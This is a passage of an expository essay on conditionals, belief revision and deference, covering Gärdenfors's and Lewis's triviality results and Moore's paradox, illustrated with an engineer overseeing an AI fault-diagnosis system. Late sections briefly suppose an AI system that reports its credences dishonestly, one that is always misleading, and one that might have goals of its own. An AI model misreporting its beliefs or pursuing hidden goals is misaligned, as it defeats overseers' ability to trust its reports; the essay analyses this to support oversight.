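Lindström identifies three assumptions behind the derivation of monotonicity: that every proposition an agent can believe has a sentence that expresses it, that conditionals express propositions, and that a conditional expresses the same proposition whatever the agent believes. He prefers to reject the third, so conditionals can still be true or false, but the proposition a conditional expresses can vary with the agent's beliefs.

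Someone who knows that the composer Bizet was French, but not where the composer Verdi came from, can say, "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French." Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can say, "If they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian." Each seems to be right, given what they know. On Lindström's account, the truth of a conditional depends partly on which possibilities the speaker's beliefs make most plausible.

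K can then contain every proposition in G without accepting every sentence that G accepts. The sentence "if valve or pump, then valve" may express one proposition in G, which the system believes, and a different one in K, which it does not. Lindström proves that a system can satisfy all the AGM postulates in this form together with the Ramsey test. His version also handles conditionals inside conditionals, which Levi's does not.

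The drawback is that people can no longer pass on a conditional just by repeating it. If the system tells the engineer "if it is not the sensor, it is the valve" and she repeats this to a technician with different information, she may be telling him something else. To preserve what the system told her, she would have to record what it believed at the time.

### Learning only facts about the plant

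Friedman and Halpern restrict what an agent can observe to sentences without conditionals. In a fault-diagnosis example from their *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, an agent sets the inputs of an electronic circuit, records the outputs and tries to work out which components have failed. It observes only whether particular lines are on or off. It knows that the faults must fit all the observations so far, and it believes whatever is true in the most plausible of the remaining cases. A conditional A > B describes how the agent ranks these cases. The conditional holds if "A and B" is more plausible than "A and not-B", or if A is impossible.

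Restricting what the system can learn would not by itself block Gärdenfors's proof, because the system in that proof learns only sentences without conditionals, such as "sensor" and "valve or pump". The restriction helps Friedman and Halpern because they also apply the AGM postulates only to beliefs about the world and let the agent's ranking determine how it revises those beliefs.

Friedman and Halpern also treat observations as knowledge in the most fully developed version of their theory. True observations cannot contradict one another, so a system that has observed that the sensor is faulty can never observe "valve or pump", and the revision that causes trouble in the proof never takes place. This assumption can hold even in a plant with unreliable instruments if, as they suggest, the system treats the reading itself as its observation. For example, it observes that the self-test returned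 a pass, which remains true even if the sensor later turns out to be broken.

One drawback is that nobody can teach the system a conditional. Suppose a manual contains the sentence "If the red lamp is lit, the pump has failed." The closest sentence without a conditional is "either the lamp is not lit or the pump has failed". But a system that believes the lamp is off already accepts that sentence, whatever it believes about the pump. Learning it therefore does not settle what the system should conclude if it finds the lamp lit.

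The theory also assumes that an observation conveys nothing beyond its own content, which Friedman and Halpern admit is a strong assumption. In their example, a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston may also conclude that cable television has reached Nepal. Similarly, when a technician reports that the valve is sound, the system also learns that somebody thought the valve was worth checking.

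### Letting new information remove conditionals

Lindström and Rabinowicz conclude that Preservation should not apply to conditionals. They propose the weaker rule that an agent that learns something compatible with its beliefs should keep its beliefs about the world but may give up other beliefs. The system can then learn "sensor", keep "sensor or valve", and drop "if valve or pump, then valve". They compare this with an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, which new information can also make false without contradicting any of its beliefs about the world.

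Their argument starts from the Ramsey test, which says that an agent accepts "if A, then B" when it is disposed to accept B on learning A. New information can make it reasonable to lose that disposition even when it is compatible with what the agent believes, as learning about the termites did in the oak tree example. The agent should then stop accepting the conditional. The reasoning behind Preservation therefore does not apply to dispositions. Preservation seemed obvious for beliefs about valves and pumps because new information that fits those beliefs gives no reason to drop them.

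Friedman and Halpern describe a problem for an even weaker rule, implied by the AGM postulates, that an agent should change nothing when it learns something it already believes. Suppose the system believes that both the sensor and the pump are sound, but is more confident about the pump. It therefore accepts "if one of them is faulty, it is the sensor". A technician then tests the sensor thoroughly and confirms that it is sound. The system already believed this, but it may now be more confident about the sensor than about the pump. If so, it should instead accept "if one of them is faulty, it is the pump".

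If new information can remove conditionals, the theory needs a rule for which ones to remove, and logicians have proposed several. The case below adapts an example that Friedman and Halpern take from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. The system believes the valve is faulty and considers the pump the only alternative. It has no view about whether the fault is intermittent or constant, and then learns that the fault is intermittent. In the table, a lower number means a more plausible possibility.

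| Possibility | At first | After "intermittent", on Craig Boutilier's rule | After "intermittent", on Darwiche and Pearl's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, intermittent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valve, constant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pump, intermittent | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pump, constant | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Boutilier's rule ranks the most plausible possibility that fits the news first and leaves the order of the others unchanged. Darwiche and Pearl's rule makes every constant fault less plausible. On both rules, the system now believes that the valve has an intermittent fault. If the technician then finds the valve sound, the system still believes that the fault is intermittent on Darwiche and Pearl's rule, but loses that belief on Boutilier's because the two kinds of pump fault are still equally plausible.

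Darwiche and Pearl's result seems more sensible here, but their rule has features that Friedman and Halpern consider arbitrary, such as always giving a newly accepted sentence the lowest possible strength. Friedman and Halpern argue that nobody can choose between such rules without first describing the situation, including how reliable the observations are. An engineer could at least find out how her system behaves in this case by asking it, "If it isn't the valve, is the fault still intermittent?"

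### Weakening the Ramsey test

Gärdenfors presented his theorem as a choice between the Ramsey test and Preservation, and was inclined to give up the test. One could keep part of the test by applying it only to belief sets that settle every question. Such a set can't be enlarged and stay consistent, so monotonicity causes no conflict. But the engineer couldn't use this restricted test on a system that is unsure what caused an alarm, which is when she most wants to ask it.

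Another option is to change the logic behind belief sets. As Arlo-Costa and Egré (2007) explain in *Notes to The Logic of Conditionals*, Hans Rott and Charles Cross proposed a consequence relation on which adding a premise can remove a conclusion. K could then contain "sensor" and "sensor or valve" without containing all the conditionals that G contains. However, expansion could then remove some of an agent's earlier beliefs. Arlo-Costa and Egré add that Makinson showed that some models of this kind still lead to triviality, although his result is not exactly about Rott and Cross's proposal.

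Bradley (2007) argues in *A Defence of the Ramsey Test* that the impossibility results count against some well-entrenched principles of rational belief and belief revision rather than against the test, since similar results can be proved without it. If he is right, weakening the test will not remove the underlying problem. Logicians have continued to develop the test. According to KTH's *New Article* (2016), Sven Ove Hansson has represented types of conditional that earlier formal accounts did not cover.

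An overseer has a further reason to keep the Ramsey test. She asks for conditionals to find out what the system would believe if it learned something. Without the test, "if A, then B" no longer expresses this, and she has to ask a different question. Restricting Preservation is a smaller loss for her, because she has little reason to want a system to keep every conditional it has ever accepted.

### What the engineer can do with a conditional report

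The engineer can still treat a conditional report as evidence about the system despite the theorem. Lindström and Rabinowicz's notation distinguishes the claim that an agent believes "if A, then B" from the claim that it would believe B after revising its beliefs by A. An observer can make the second claim without adding a conditional to the system's beliefs. For example, the engineer can write in her own log, "At 2 a.m., the system would have concluded 'valve' from 'valve or pump'." If the system learns at 3 a.m. that the sensor is faulty, her entry is still correct about 2 a.m., but she needs to ask again to find out what the system would now conclude.

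How far she should trust the entry depends on the answer's likelihood ratio, as with any report. She may be able to check the answer by giving a copy of the system the information and seeing what it concludes. Such experiments can test whether language models change their minds as they say they would, a question to which Gärdenfors's theorem is irrelevant.

She can also use the report to form her own view of the plant. Suppose she asks what is wrong if the sensor is sound, and the system answers "the valve". She can tell the technician to test the sensor first and check the valve if the sensor passes. Asking for a probability instead of a plain answer raises a related problem, because David Lewis proved a similar triviality result about the probabilities of conditionals.

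The theorem does prevent the engineer from both storing the reported "if A, then B" as one more sentence in a file of the system's beliefs and revising the whole file by the AGM postulates.

Suppose the plant runs two copies of the system with different data. One has a normal trace from the pump, so it accepts "sensor or valve". The other has a normal reading from the valve, so it accepts "sensor or pump". The engineer asks each copy what it would conclude if the fault were in the valve or the pump. The first answers "the valve" and the second answers "the pump". Both answers are honest and reasonable given each copy's data.

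She enters all of this in one file. "Sensor or valve" and "sensor or pump", together with the single-cause assumption, imply that the sensor is faulty, so the file contains "sensor" and both conditionals. An hour later, the technician finds that the sensor works, which leaves "valve or pump". If she applies the stored conditionals, she will conclude that the valve and the pump are both faulty, although there is only one fault. An engineer who remembered where the answers came from would see that either the pump trace or the valve reading must have misled one of the copies. The file does not show this, because it contains the conditionals without the data that supported them.

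Levi, Lindström, Friedman and Halpern, and Lindström and Rabinowicz disagree about what conditionals are, but on all their accounts the engineer should not carry these sentences over automatically. She could store the beliefs about the plant with a ranking and work out the conditionals when she needs them. For example, if she considers the pump trace more reliable than the valve reading, she can rank a valve fault as more plausible than a pump fault, and the file will give "valve" once the sensor proves sound.

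Conditional reports can help her build such a ranking. "If valve or pump, then valve" means that the system finds a valve fault more plausible than a pump fault, so she can record that comparison instead of the sentence. She still needs a rule for changing the ranking when new information comes in, and the case of the intermittent fault shows that reasonable-looking rules can give different results. Asking the system again after each important reading may be simpler.

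She might also save the conditional in a language model's memory, as a note for the model to read at the start of the next shift. The theorem does not predict the result, since a language model need not follow the AGM postulates. But the model might treat last night's "if valve or pump, then valve" as a fact about the plant, even after someone has discovered that the pump trace behind it came from a faulty gauge. The note would be safer if it also recorded when the model answered and which readings it had then.

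## Reported probabilities: Lewis's result and the limits of deference

The engineer asks her system how confident it is that, if the fault is in the valve or the pump, it is in the valve. The system considers all three faults equally likely, and it answers "50%". In 1976, ten years before Gärdenfors published his theorem about belief sets, David Lewis proved that absurd results follow from treating this number as the system's confidence that the "if" sentence is true. That is the natural reading, since we read other stated credences the same way.

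### Stalnaker's Thesis

In 1970 Robert Stalnaker proposed the rule that makes "50%" the right answer. According to Stalnaker's Thesis, a rational agent's credence in "if A, B" equals its credence in B given A, provided that its credence in A is above zero. Writing C for the agent's credences,

C(if A, B) = C(B | A) = C(A and B) / C(A).

In the engineer's question, A is "valve or pump" and B is "valve". The system's credence in "valve or pump" is 2/3 and its credence in "valve" is 1/3, so the ratio is 1/2.

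Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for epistemic modalities*, give two reasons to accept the thesis. First, it matches how people judge conditionals. If Maria may have tossed a fair die, the natural probability for "if Maria tossed the die, it landed on 1 or 2" is 1/3, and experiments support such judgements. Second, it extends the idea behind the Ramsey test from belief sets to credences.

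### Lewis's result

Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, give a short version of Lewis's proof. They assume that the thesis holds for every reasonable set of credences, and that an agent with reasonable credences still has reasonable ones after it conditionalizes on new information. In the plant, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the system learns that the valve is sound. Its credence in a valve fault falls to 0, and its credences in a sensor fault and a pump fault rise to 1/2 each.
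2. Its credence in "valve" given "valve or pump" is now 0, because only the pump could make "valve or pump" true.
3. By Stalnaker's Thesis, its credence in "if valve or pump, then valve" is now 0 too.
4. Since the system conditionalized, this new credence equals its old credence in the conditional given that the valve is sound. So that was already 0.
5. The system therefore never gave any credence to the conditional being true while the valve was sound. For this system, the conditional implies that the valve is faulty.
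6. A sentence cannot be more probable than something it implies, so the system's original credence in the conditional was at most 1/3. But the thesis makes it 1/2.

The same reasoning applies whenever the agent considers it possible that A is true and B is false. Almost every conditional would then imply its "then" part, which is plainly wrong. In Russell and Hawthorne's example, you can learn that if Andrew is at the talk, he is happy, and still not know whether he is happy.

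Lewis drew further conclusions. Charlow, in *The Spectre of Triviality*, derives one of them in a few lines. An agent's credence in any claim is an average of its credence given B and its credence given not-B, weighted by how probable each is:

C(if A, B) = C(if A, B | B) × C(B) + C(if A, B | not-B) × C(not-B).

An agent that has learned B is certain of B whatever else it supposes, so by the thesis C(if A, B | B) is 1. By the numbered steps, C(if A, B | not-B) is 0. The sum is therefore C(B). But the thesis also sets C(if A, B) equal to C(B | A), so C(B | A) = C(B), and learning A can never change the agent's credence in B. The plant's system could test the sensor, find it sound, and be no more confident than before that the valve was faulty. Lewis also derived from the thesis that no three possible propositions can exclude one another, which would rule out a plant with three rival faults,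 just as Gärdenfors's theorem did.

A proposition with the right probability is easy to find at any single moment, and the problem arises only when the system learns something. Suppose "if valve or pump, then valve" is true whenever the valve is faulty, false whenever the pump is faulty, and true in half the cases where the sensor is faulty. Its probability is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as the thesis requires. Now suppose a test shows that the valve is sound. The conditional is still true in half the sensor cases, so conditionalization gives it a credence of 1/4, while the thesis requires 0.

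### Limiting the thesis

One could deny that the thesis still holds after an agent learns that B is false. Charlow discusses a case from Daniel Rothschild in which a defect reliably makes a car's airbag deploy in a crash at 35 mph. Suppose "if the car crashes at 35 mph, the airbag will deploy" means that someone knows there will be no such crash unless the airbag deploys. That can be true even if the airbag never deploys, so a person who learns that it did not deploy can still give the conditional some credence.

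Charlow replies that people don't seem to use conditionals this way. Given that the airbag doesn't deploy, they would say there is no chance it will deploy if the car crashes. Similarly, an engineer who has just seen that the valve is intact would reject "if it's the valve or the pump, it's the valve" outright rather than call it 25% likely.

### Denying that conditionals are true or false

Lewis was attracted to Ernest Adams's view that conditionals have no truth conditions, so that a credence in one is not a probability that anything is true. He recognized that this alone does not stop his proof, which relies on the laws of probability and does not use the notion of truth. He suggested changing those laws, either by refusing to join conditionals to other sentences with "and" or by no longer adding the probabilities of exclusive cases when the cases involve conditionals.

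Russell and Hawthorne point out that their version of the proof never joins a conditional to another sentence and never adds probabilities. An obvious objection is that textbooks define the credence in a conditional given not-B as a ratio whose numerator is the credence in "not-B and (if A, B)". They answer that conditional credences make sense without the ratio. A perfectly sharp dart thrown at a square has zero probability of landing exactly on the left edge, so the ratio is undefined, but if the dart does land there, it is sensible to assign probability 1/2 to its being in the upper half. Someone who doesn't allow conditionals to be joined to other sentences with "and" can still ask how confident to be in a conditional after learning not-B.

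Russell and Hawthorne then prove the result again without numbers. The new proof needs a version of the thesis for ruling things out and two assumptions about supposing. The first is that supposing a plain claim is false rules it out. The second is that if supposing one thing rules out another, supposing the other rules out the first. Anyone who wants to keep the thesis has to reject the second assumption. Dynamic semantics, a theory on which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to a body of information, offers a way to reject it. Someone who has no idea which part failed can accept "it might be the valve" and then learn that it isn't, but someone who has already ruled out the valve cannot then accept that it might be the valve. Russell and Hawthorne consider this the most promising defence of the thesis, but they do not say that it succeeds.

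A more radical view is that nobody can have a credence in a conditional at all. This view rejects the thesis, which assigns credences to conditionals. Santorio (2018), in *Credence for Epistemic Discourse*, thinks that increasingly popular theories in which conditionals do not express propositions must either accept this view or adopt a nonstandard theory of probability.

### Letting the meaning vary

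Contextualists hold that a conditional expresses different propositions for people with different information, as in Lindström's reply to Gärdenfors. On this view, the proof rests on an ambiguity, because the system gave a credence of 1/2 to one proposition and gives 0 to a different one after the valve tests sound.

Justin Khoo and Matthew Mandelkern support a view of this kind with a story about scratch cards. Ginger can buy the last of 100 cards, 99 of which win the buyer Friday off. Jim says that if she buys it, she will win. Mark thinks this very likely, although he doubts that she will buy such an expensive card. On Friday they see her at work, so she did not win. Khoo and Mandelkern think Mark can still believe that Jim may have been right, because Ginger probably never bought the card. Charlow thinks Mark should conclude that Jim was wrong, because there is no chance that Ginger won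 and therefore no chance that she won if she bought the card.

Charlow adds that a few convincing stories would not be enough, because the absurd result follows for any conditional that behaves as the thesis predicts. Suppose a note about a poker game reads "if Pete called, he won", and its reader then learns that Pete couldn't have won. She will conclude that the note was wrong. But if the note can't be right when Pete lost, anyone who learns that it was right can conclude that Pete won, even though he may have folded.

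Goldstein and Santorio object that speakers don't notice any such shift in meaning. If Alice and Bob have different information and assign different probabilities to "if it's raining in Melbourne, it's raining in Sydney too", they seem to disagree about a single proposition. On the contextualist account, each is assessing a different proposition.

### Replacing conditionalization

Goldstein and Santorio keep the link between conditionals and supposition and give up conditionalization instead. Their argument starts with a fair die. Before anyone knows the result, "if it didn't land on two or four, it landed on six" has a probability of 1/4, because six is one of the four remaining numbers. Someone then learns that the number is even. The conditional is now certain, but conditionalization would raise its probability only to 1/2. (The conditional implies that the number is even, so its probability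 given "even" is 1/4 divided by 1/2.)

Their alternative, Hyperconditionalization, agrees with conditionalization for sentences without conditionals or words such as "might" and "must". To assign probabilities to conditionals, they divide each possibility according to what the fallback would be. In the plant, one of these finer possibilities is "sensor; failing that, valve; failing that, pump". There are six such orders, each with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The conditional "if valve or pump, then valve" is true in the three orders that put the valve before the pump, so its probability is 1/2. The two rules then give these results:

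| What the system has learned | Credence in the conditional, by conditionalization | Credence in the conditional, by Goldstein and Santorio's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The sensor is sound | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The valve is sound | 1/4 | 0 |
| The pump is sound | 3/4 | 1 |

Most people would probably agree with the last column. However, a well-known defence of conditionalization is that an agent who plans to update in any other way can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. McNamara and Zhang argue in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, Rational Updating* that this defence depends on a controversial assumption about how rational agents evaluate betting plans. Without that assumption, they say, such arguments support a more general rule, which also agrees with conditionalization on factual sentences.

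### Asking for two credences

Without waiting for philosophers to settle this, the engineer can treat "50% that if it's the valve or the pump, it's the valve" as the ratio of the system's credence in "valve" to its credence in "valve or pump", and ask for both. Both are credences in ordinary claims about the plant, and no sentence has to have the ratio as its own probability, so Lewis's proof does not rule out this reading. When a test shows that the valve is sound, the two credences change to 0 and 1/2, and their ratio is 0, as it should be.

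The two numbers also contain more information than the ratio. A system that gives 1/3 to "valve" and 2/3 to "valve or pump" would answer "50%", and so would one that gives them 0.05 and 0.1. But the second system is 90% confident that the sensor is at fault, so the engineer would want to send her technician there first. If she finds that the sensor is broken, she can score both of the system's credences with the Brier rule, which she could not do with the conditional. She can also catch some inconsistencies, such as when a system reports 1/3 and 2/3 but elsewhere claims to be 70% confident of the conditional.

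The ratio is undefined if the system is certain that the sensor is at fault, because both credences are then 0. The system may still be disposed to blame the valve if it learns that it was wrong about the sensor, but she can only discover this by asking how it would revise its beliefs.

### Learning from a conditional

Sometimes the new information a system receives is a conditional. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 1/3 to a pump fault and, given a fault, equal probabilities to a hot and a cool bearing. Someone tells it, "If the pump is faulty, its bearing is hot." What probability should it now assign to a pump fault?

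It could treat the news as "either the pump is sound or its bearing is hot". That rules out a faulty pump with a cool bearing, which had a probability of 1/6, so the probability of a pump fault falls from 1/3 to (1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5. Or it could leave the probability of a fault at 1/3 and change only its expectations about the bearing. Goldstein and Santorio's theory gives the first answer, because in that theory learning a conditional has the same effect as learning the corresponding "either ... or" sentence.

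The better answer seems to depend on how the speaker knows. If a technician has tested for every pump fault that leaves the bearing cool and found none, a pump fault has become less likely, so 1/5 is right. If he has read in the manual that faults in this model always heat the bearing, he has learned about this type of pump but not about tonight's alarm, so the figure should stay at 1/3.

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) argue in *Learning from Conditionals* that widely accepted Bayesian norms pick out one privileged way to update on a conditional. In their procedure, an agent that learns "if A, then B" with less than certainty raises its credence in B given A. It also raises its credence in A if it already considered B more likely than not, and lowers its credence in A if it considered B less likely than not. This makes sense when B is evidence about A. An engineer who thinks the bearing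 is probably cool, and learns that a faulty pump would very probably heat it, should become less confident that the pump is faulty.

But suppose a colleague tells her, "If the pump has failed, we'll very probably miss Friday's delivery." She had thought the plant would probably make the delivery, so the procedure lowers her credence in a pump fault. It shouldn't, because the delivery schedule is no evidence about the pump. Eva and colleagues deal with a similar difficulty by supposing that the listener also learns an unstated fact. Here that fact might be that the plant has no spare pump, which is irrelevant to whether the pump has failed. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the engineer needs to know the background to a conditional before she can decide what to learn from it.

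### Claims about what is probable

Russell and Hawthorne show that their proof does not depend on any special feature of "if". One principle says that, given that A is probably true, one should be more than 50% confident in A. If this principle still holds after an agent learns that A is false, then "probably A" implies A. They prove similar results for "it might be that A", for "A is more probable than B", and for the principle that, given that the probability of A is x, one's credence in A should be x.

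It is therefore unclear what the engineer should write down when a system says "the valve is 90% likely to be faulty". One popular view is that believing this sentence means having a credence of 0.9 that the valve is faulty. Goldstein (2017), in *Triviality results for probabilistic modals*, proves that this view allows an agent only credences of 0 and 1 if such sentences express ordinary propositions and believing a proposition means having a high enough credence in it. He also concludes that the dynamic theories Russell and Hawthorne favour can preserve principles of this kind only if "it is 90% likely that" no longer obeys the laws of probability.

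As with conditional reports, she can more safely log a dated fact about the system, such as "At 2 a.m. the system's credence in a valve fault was 0.9." But she will want to draw a conclusion about the valve from that entry, and Russell and Hawthorne's proof limits how she can do that.

### Unlimited deference

To defer to a system is to adopt its credence as one's own. If C now stands for the engineer's credences and V for a valve fault, she defers about the valve when

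C(V | the system's credence in V is x) = x.

Suppose she followed this rule whatever else she had learned. A technician opens the valve, and she sees for herself that it is intact, so her credence in V is now 0. She hasn't yet asked the system, so for all she knows its credence in V is 0.9. The rule says that her credence in V, given that the system's credence is 0.9, should be 0.9. But she has ruled V out, so her credence in V is 0 given anything she still considers possible. She can satisfy the rule only if she is certain that the system's credence is not 0.9. So before she looked, she would have had to believe that the system could have a credence of 0.9 in V only if the valve was faulty.

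If she saw a broken valve, her credence in V would be 1, the rule would again require 0.9, and she would again have to be certain that the system's credence was something else. An engineer who defers without limit must therefore believe that the system's credence in V is never strictly between 0 and 1. She has to regard the system as certain and correct about everything she could check.

The rule is quite sensible for someone who knows nothing else. Imagine 100 alarms at the plant, with a system whose credences match the results:

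| System's credence in a valve fault | Valve faulty | Valve sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 alarms | 5 alarms |
| 0.1 | 5 alarms | 45 alarms |

Before anyone looks at the valve, the engineer should adopt the system's probability of 0.9 that it is faulty, since the valve was faulty in 45 of the 50 alarms in that row. Once she has seen that the valve is intact, only the other five alarms are relevant, and her credence that it is faulty should be 0. No system could do better without the information from her inspection.

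Weaker evidence also matters. Suppose she looks at the valve from outside and sees no leak. Whatever the system's credence, 80% of sound valves and 20% of faulty ones show no leak. Of the 50 alarms in the 0.9 row, 9 would therefore have a faulty valve that shows no leak, and 4 a sound valve that shows no leak. If the system doesn't know that there is no visible leak, she should be 9/13, or about 69%, confident of a valve fault. If its 0.9 already takes this into account, she should keep the 0.9, because otherwise she would count the same evidence twice.

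### Why this result leaves the report's meaning alone

The proof about deference follows the same steps as the one about conditionals, but the two call for different responses. People accept Stalnaker's Thesis as part of an account of what conditionals mean. An overseer who gives it up no longer knows what a system is 50% confident of and has to reinterpret the report, for instance as a ratio.

The sentence "The system's credence in a valve fault is 0.9" needs no reinterpretation. It is true or false depending on the state of the system, whatever having that credence consists in. It stays true when the engineer learns something the system doesn't know. She has no reason to give up conditionalization or the laws of probability for such a sentence. She only has to stop assuming that the system's credence is the right one for her no matter what she has learned.

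### Deferring to what the system would think

Philosophers have studied the same problem for other experts. *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents, objective chances and one's own future credences among the things a person might defer to. Under the simplest principle, a person should adopt the expert's opinions, given any hypothesis about what those opinions are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls this principle Reflection and counts proposals by Lewis and Haim Gaifman among its versions.

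A natural repair is to defer to the system's actual credence only when it has all of one's evidence, and otherwise to adopt the credence it would have if it did. If E is everything relevant that the engineer knows and the system does not, her credence in V should be the system's credence in V given E. When E includes "the valve is intact", that credence is 0, and the contradiction disappears.

She can apply this rule by asking the system for two credences and dividing one by the other. In the case of the missing leak, a system with a credence of 0.9 in a valve fault, and the right view of how often faulty valves leak, gives 0.18 to "faulty valve and no leak" and 0.26 to "no leak". She should therefore adopt a credence of 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, in a valve fault. She could instead tell the system that there is no leak and ask again. Either method requires her to trust the system's judgement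 about what leaks indicate, as well as about the valve.

### Systems unsure of their own credences

An expert can also lack information about itself. Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if it is not certain what its own opinions are, or not certain that they are the ones worth deferring to. Reflection is impossible with a modest expert. Suppose a system has particular credences but is only 70% sure that it has them. An engineer who supposes that it has exactly those credences is, under that supposition, certain that it has them. She therefore cannot adopt all the system's opinions, because they include its 70% confidence about its own credences.

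Ned Hall, Lewis and Adam Elga defended a revised principle, New Reflection, for such cases. It tells people to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned what its own opinions were. The reasoning is the same as for the missing leak, since the engineer supposes something about the system that the system itself doesn't know.

Dorst and colleagues accept New Reflection but show that it permits deference to a system that is always misleading. In a version of their example set in the plant, either the valve or the pump has failed, and the system always gives a credence of 0.8 to the wrong fault. The engineer considers the two faults equally likely. If the valve has failed, the system favours the pump, but if it learned that it favoured the pump, it would conclude that the valve has failed. The engineer would conclude the same on learning the system's credences, so New Reflection is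 satisfied. Yet nobody should rely on the system's actual credences. If a correct bet on the fault wins 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, betting on the part the system favours always loses a point, while the engineer expects to break even if she picks a part without consulting the system.

They therefore propose a stronger condition, called Value. A person defers to an expert in this sense if she expects to do at least as well, in any decision, by relying on the expert's probabilities as by relying on her own. An expert can meet this condition without being sure of itself. Suppose the system gives 0.9 to a valve fault when the valve has failed, and 0.8 to a pump fault when the pump has failed. The engineer gives each fault 0.5, which is further from the truth in both cases, so she should prefer decisions based on the system's probabilities.

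It might seem enough to require that, when the system is at least 70% confident of something, the engineer is at least 70% confident too, and likewise for every other percentage. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample, even to a stronger version that also covers conditional credences. In the plant, it looks like this:

| | Sensor | Valve | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
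| The system's, if the sensor has failed | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The system's, if the valve has failed | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The system's, if the pump has failed | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Points from a certain bet | +29 | −3 | −13 |

Whichever part has failed, the bet looks profitable by the system's credences, but by her own credences the engineer should expect to lose 0.26 points. She therefore shouldn't let the system's credences decide whether she takes the bet, even though she satisfies the condition about percentages. Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to a similar condition on estimates of any quantity, such as points, money or hours of lost production: given that the expert's estimate is at least some number, one's own estimate should be at least that number too.

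They describe deference as giving someone power of attorney, but an overseer of an AI system should take the phrase narrowly, because their definition combines the expert's probabilities with the overseer's own goals. An engineer may have good reason to use a system's credences when she decides which part to repair, but no good reason to let the system decide if it might have goals of its own.

She also has only the system's report of its credence. Suppose the system reports a credence of 0.9 in a valve fault. She is 80% confident that this is its real credence, in which case she would defer to it. If the report is dishonest, she thinks it provides no evidence about the fault, and she would keep her earlier credence of 0.3. Her new credence should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

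Deference can also be limited to a subject. As Dorst and colleagues put it, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The engineer may have thousands of old alarms that support deferring to the system about valves and pumps, but these give her much less reason to defer to its credences about itself, such as how likely it is to be wrong about a kind of fault it has never seen.

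## Belief reports that stop being true once they are learned

At 2:00 the engineer asks her system whether the valve is faulty, and it answers, "I have no view." The answer is honest and correct. At 2:05 a technician opens the valve, finds it faulty, and tells the system. The system now has a view, so the same answer would now be false, even though the technician told it only about the valve.

Reports about the plant don't usually stop being true when they are learned, because learning about a valve doesn't change the valve. But learning does change the system's beliefs, so it can make a report about those beliefs false. The standard rules for revising beliefs don't account for this difference, and give absurd results once a belief set contains sentences about itself.

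### Learning something one had no view about

Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *Belief Change for Introspective Agents*, demonstrate the problem with two stories about rain in Uppsala, which work equally well in the plant. Suppose the system believes neither that the valve is faulty nor that it is sound. It is aware of this, so its belief set contains "I do not believe that the valve is faulty". It then learns that the valve is faulty, and follows two of the postulates behind Gärdenfors's theorem:

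1. By Success, it now believes that the valve is faulty.
2. This news was compatible with everything it believed, since it had no view about the valve.
3. By Preservation, it therefore keeps all its old beliefs, including "I do not believe that the valve is faulty".
4. It now believes "The valve is faulty, and I do not believe that it is."

Sentences of this kind are the subject of Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I do not believe it" can be true, since rain falls whether or not anyone notices, yet nobody can sensibly assert or believe it. Lindström and Rabinowicz adopt what they call Moore's principle, that a consistent agent never believes "A, and I do not believe A". Under that principle, merely learning a truth about a valve has made the system inconsistent. Even without the principle, the system has acquired a false belief, because it now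 does believe that the valve is faulty.

Fuhrmann presented a related paradox about the word "might" in *Reflective modalities and theory change* (1989), and Isaac Levi discussed the same difficulty in 1988. Before the technician calls, the system accepts "the valve might be sound", meaning that its beliefs don't rule this out. If it keeps that sentence after learning that the valve is faulty, it believes both that the valve is faulty and that its beliefs don't rule out the valve being sound.

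Preservation is the obvious principle to blame, and it fails here much as it did for conditionals. One could try to repair it by having the system first give up any belief that learning the new information would make false. For example, the system would give up "I do not believe that the valve is faulty" before adding "the valve is faulty". Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *DDL Unlimited*, call this cautious expansion and find two problems with it.

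The system may also believe that it believes that it does not believe the valve is faulty, and so on. These further beliefs disappear along with the original one only if the system is never wrong about its own beliefs, which is a strong assumption about any system. The repair also doesn't solve the problem in the other story.

### A truth the system cannot believe

This time the engineer, who has seen the broken valve, tells the system, "The valve is faulty, and you do not believe it." She is right on both counts. The system should be able to learn this, since it is true, but Success and Moore's principle imply that it can't if two other plausible principles also hold:

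- Consistency: learning a truth never makes a consistent system inconsistent.
- Possibility of revision: the system has some way of revising its beliefs by any sentence.

The last principle implies that the system can revise its beliefs using what the engineer said. By Success, it then believes "The valve is faulty, and I do not believe it", so Moore's principle implies that its beliefs are inconsistent. But the engineer told it the truth, so Consistency implies that its beliefs are consistent.

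The argument works for any truth that a consistent system does not yet believe. If all four principles hold, there can be no such truths, so the system must already believe everything that is true. A monitoring system, for example, would know the cause of every alarm even if it had no sensors. The system can't have any false beliefs either. If it believed that the pump was faulty when the pump was sound, it would also believe that the pump was sound, and would contradict itself.

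Lindström and Rabinowicz prove a companion result about ordinary corrections. Suppose the engineer says, "You believe that the valve is faulty, but it is sound." If the system accepts this as true of its state after the correction, it believes that the valve is sound and that it believes the valve is faulty. Assume that whenever it believes that it believes something, it does believe it. It then believes that the valve is both sound and faulty. Given the other principles, the system could never have held a false belief.

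People handle such corrections easily. A technician who hears "You think it's the valve, but it's the pump" understands that the first half describes what he thought before he heard the sentence, so he doesn't try to keep thinking it's the valve.

### When a belief is held and what it is about

Lindström and Rabinowicz propose to solve the problem by building this understanding into the logic. They distinguish the state in which an agent holds a belief from the state that the belief is about. The truth of a sentence then depends on both states, so logicians call the theory a two-dimensional semantics.

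After the technician's call at 2:05, the system can have beliefs about how things were at 2:00 as well as about how they are now:

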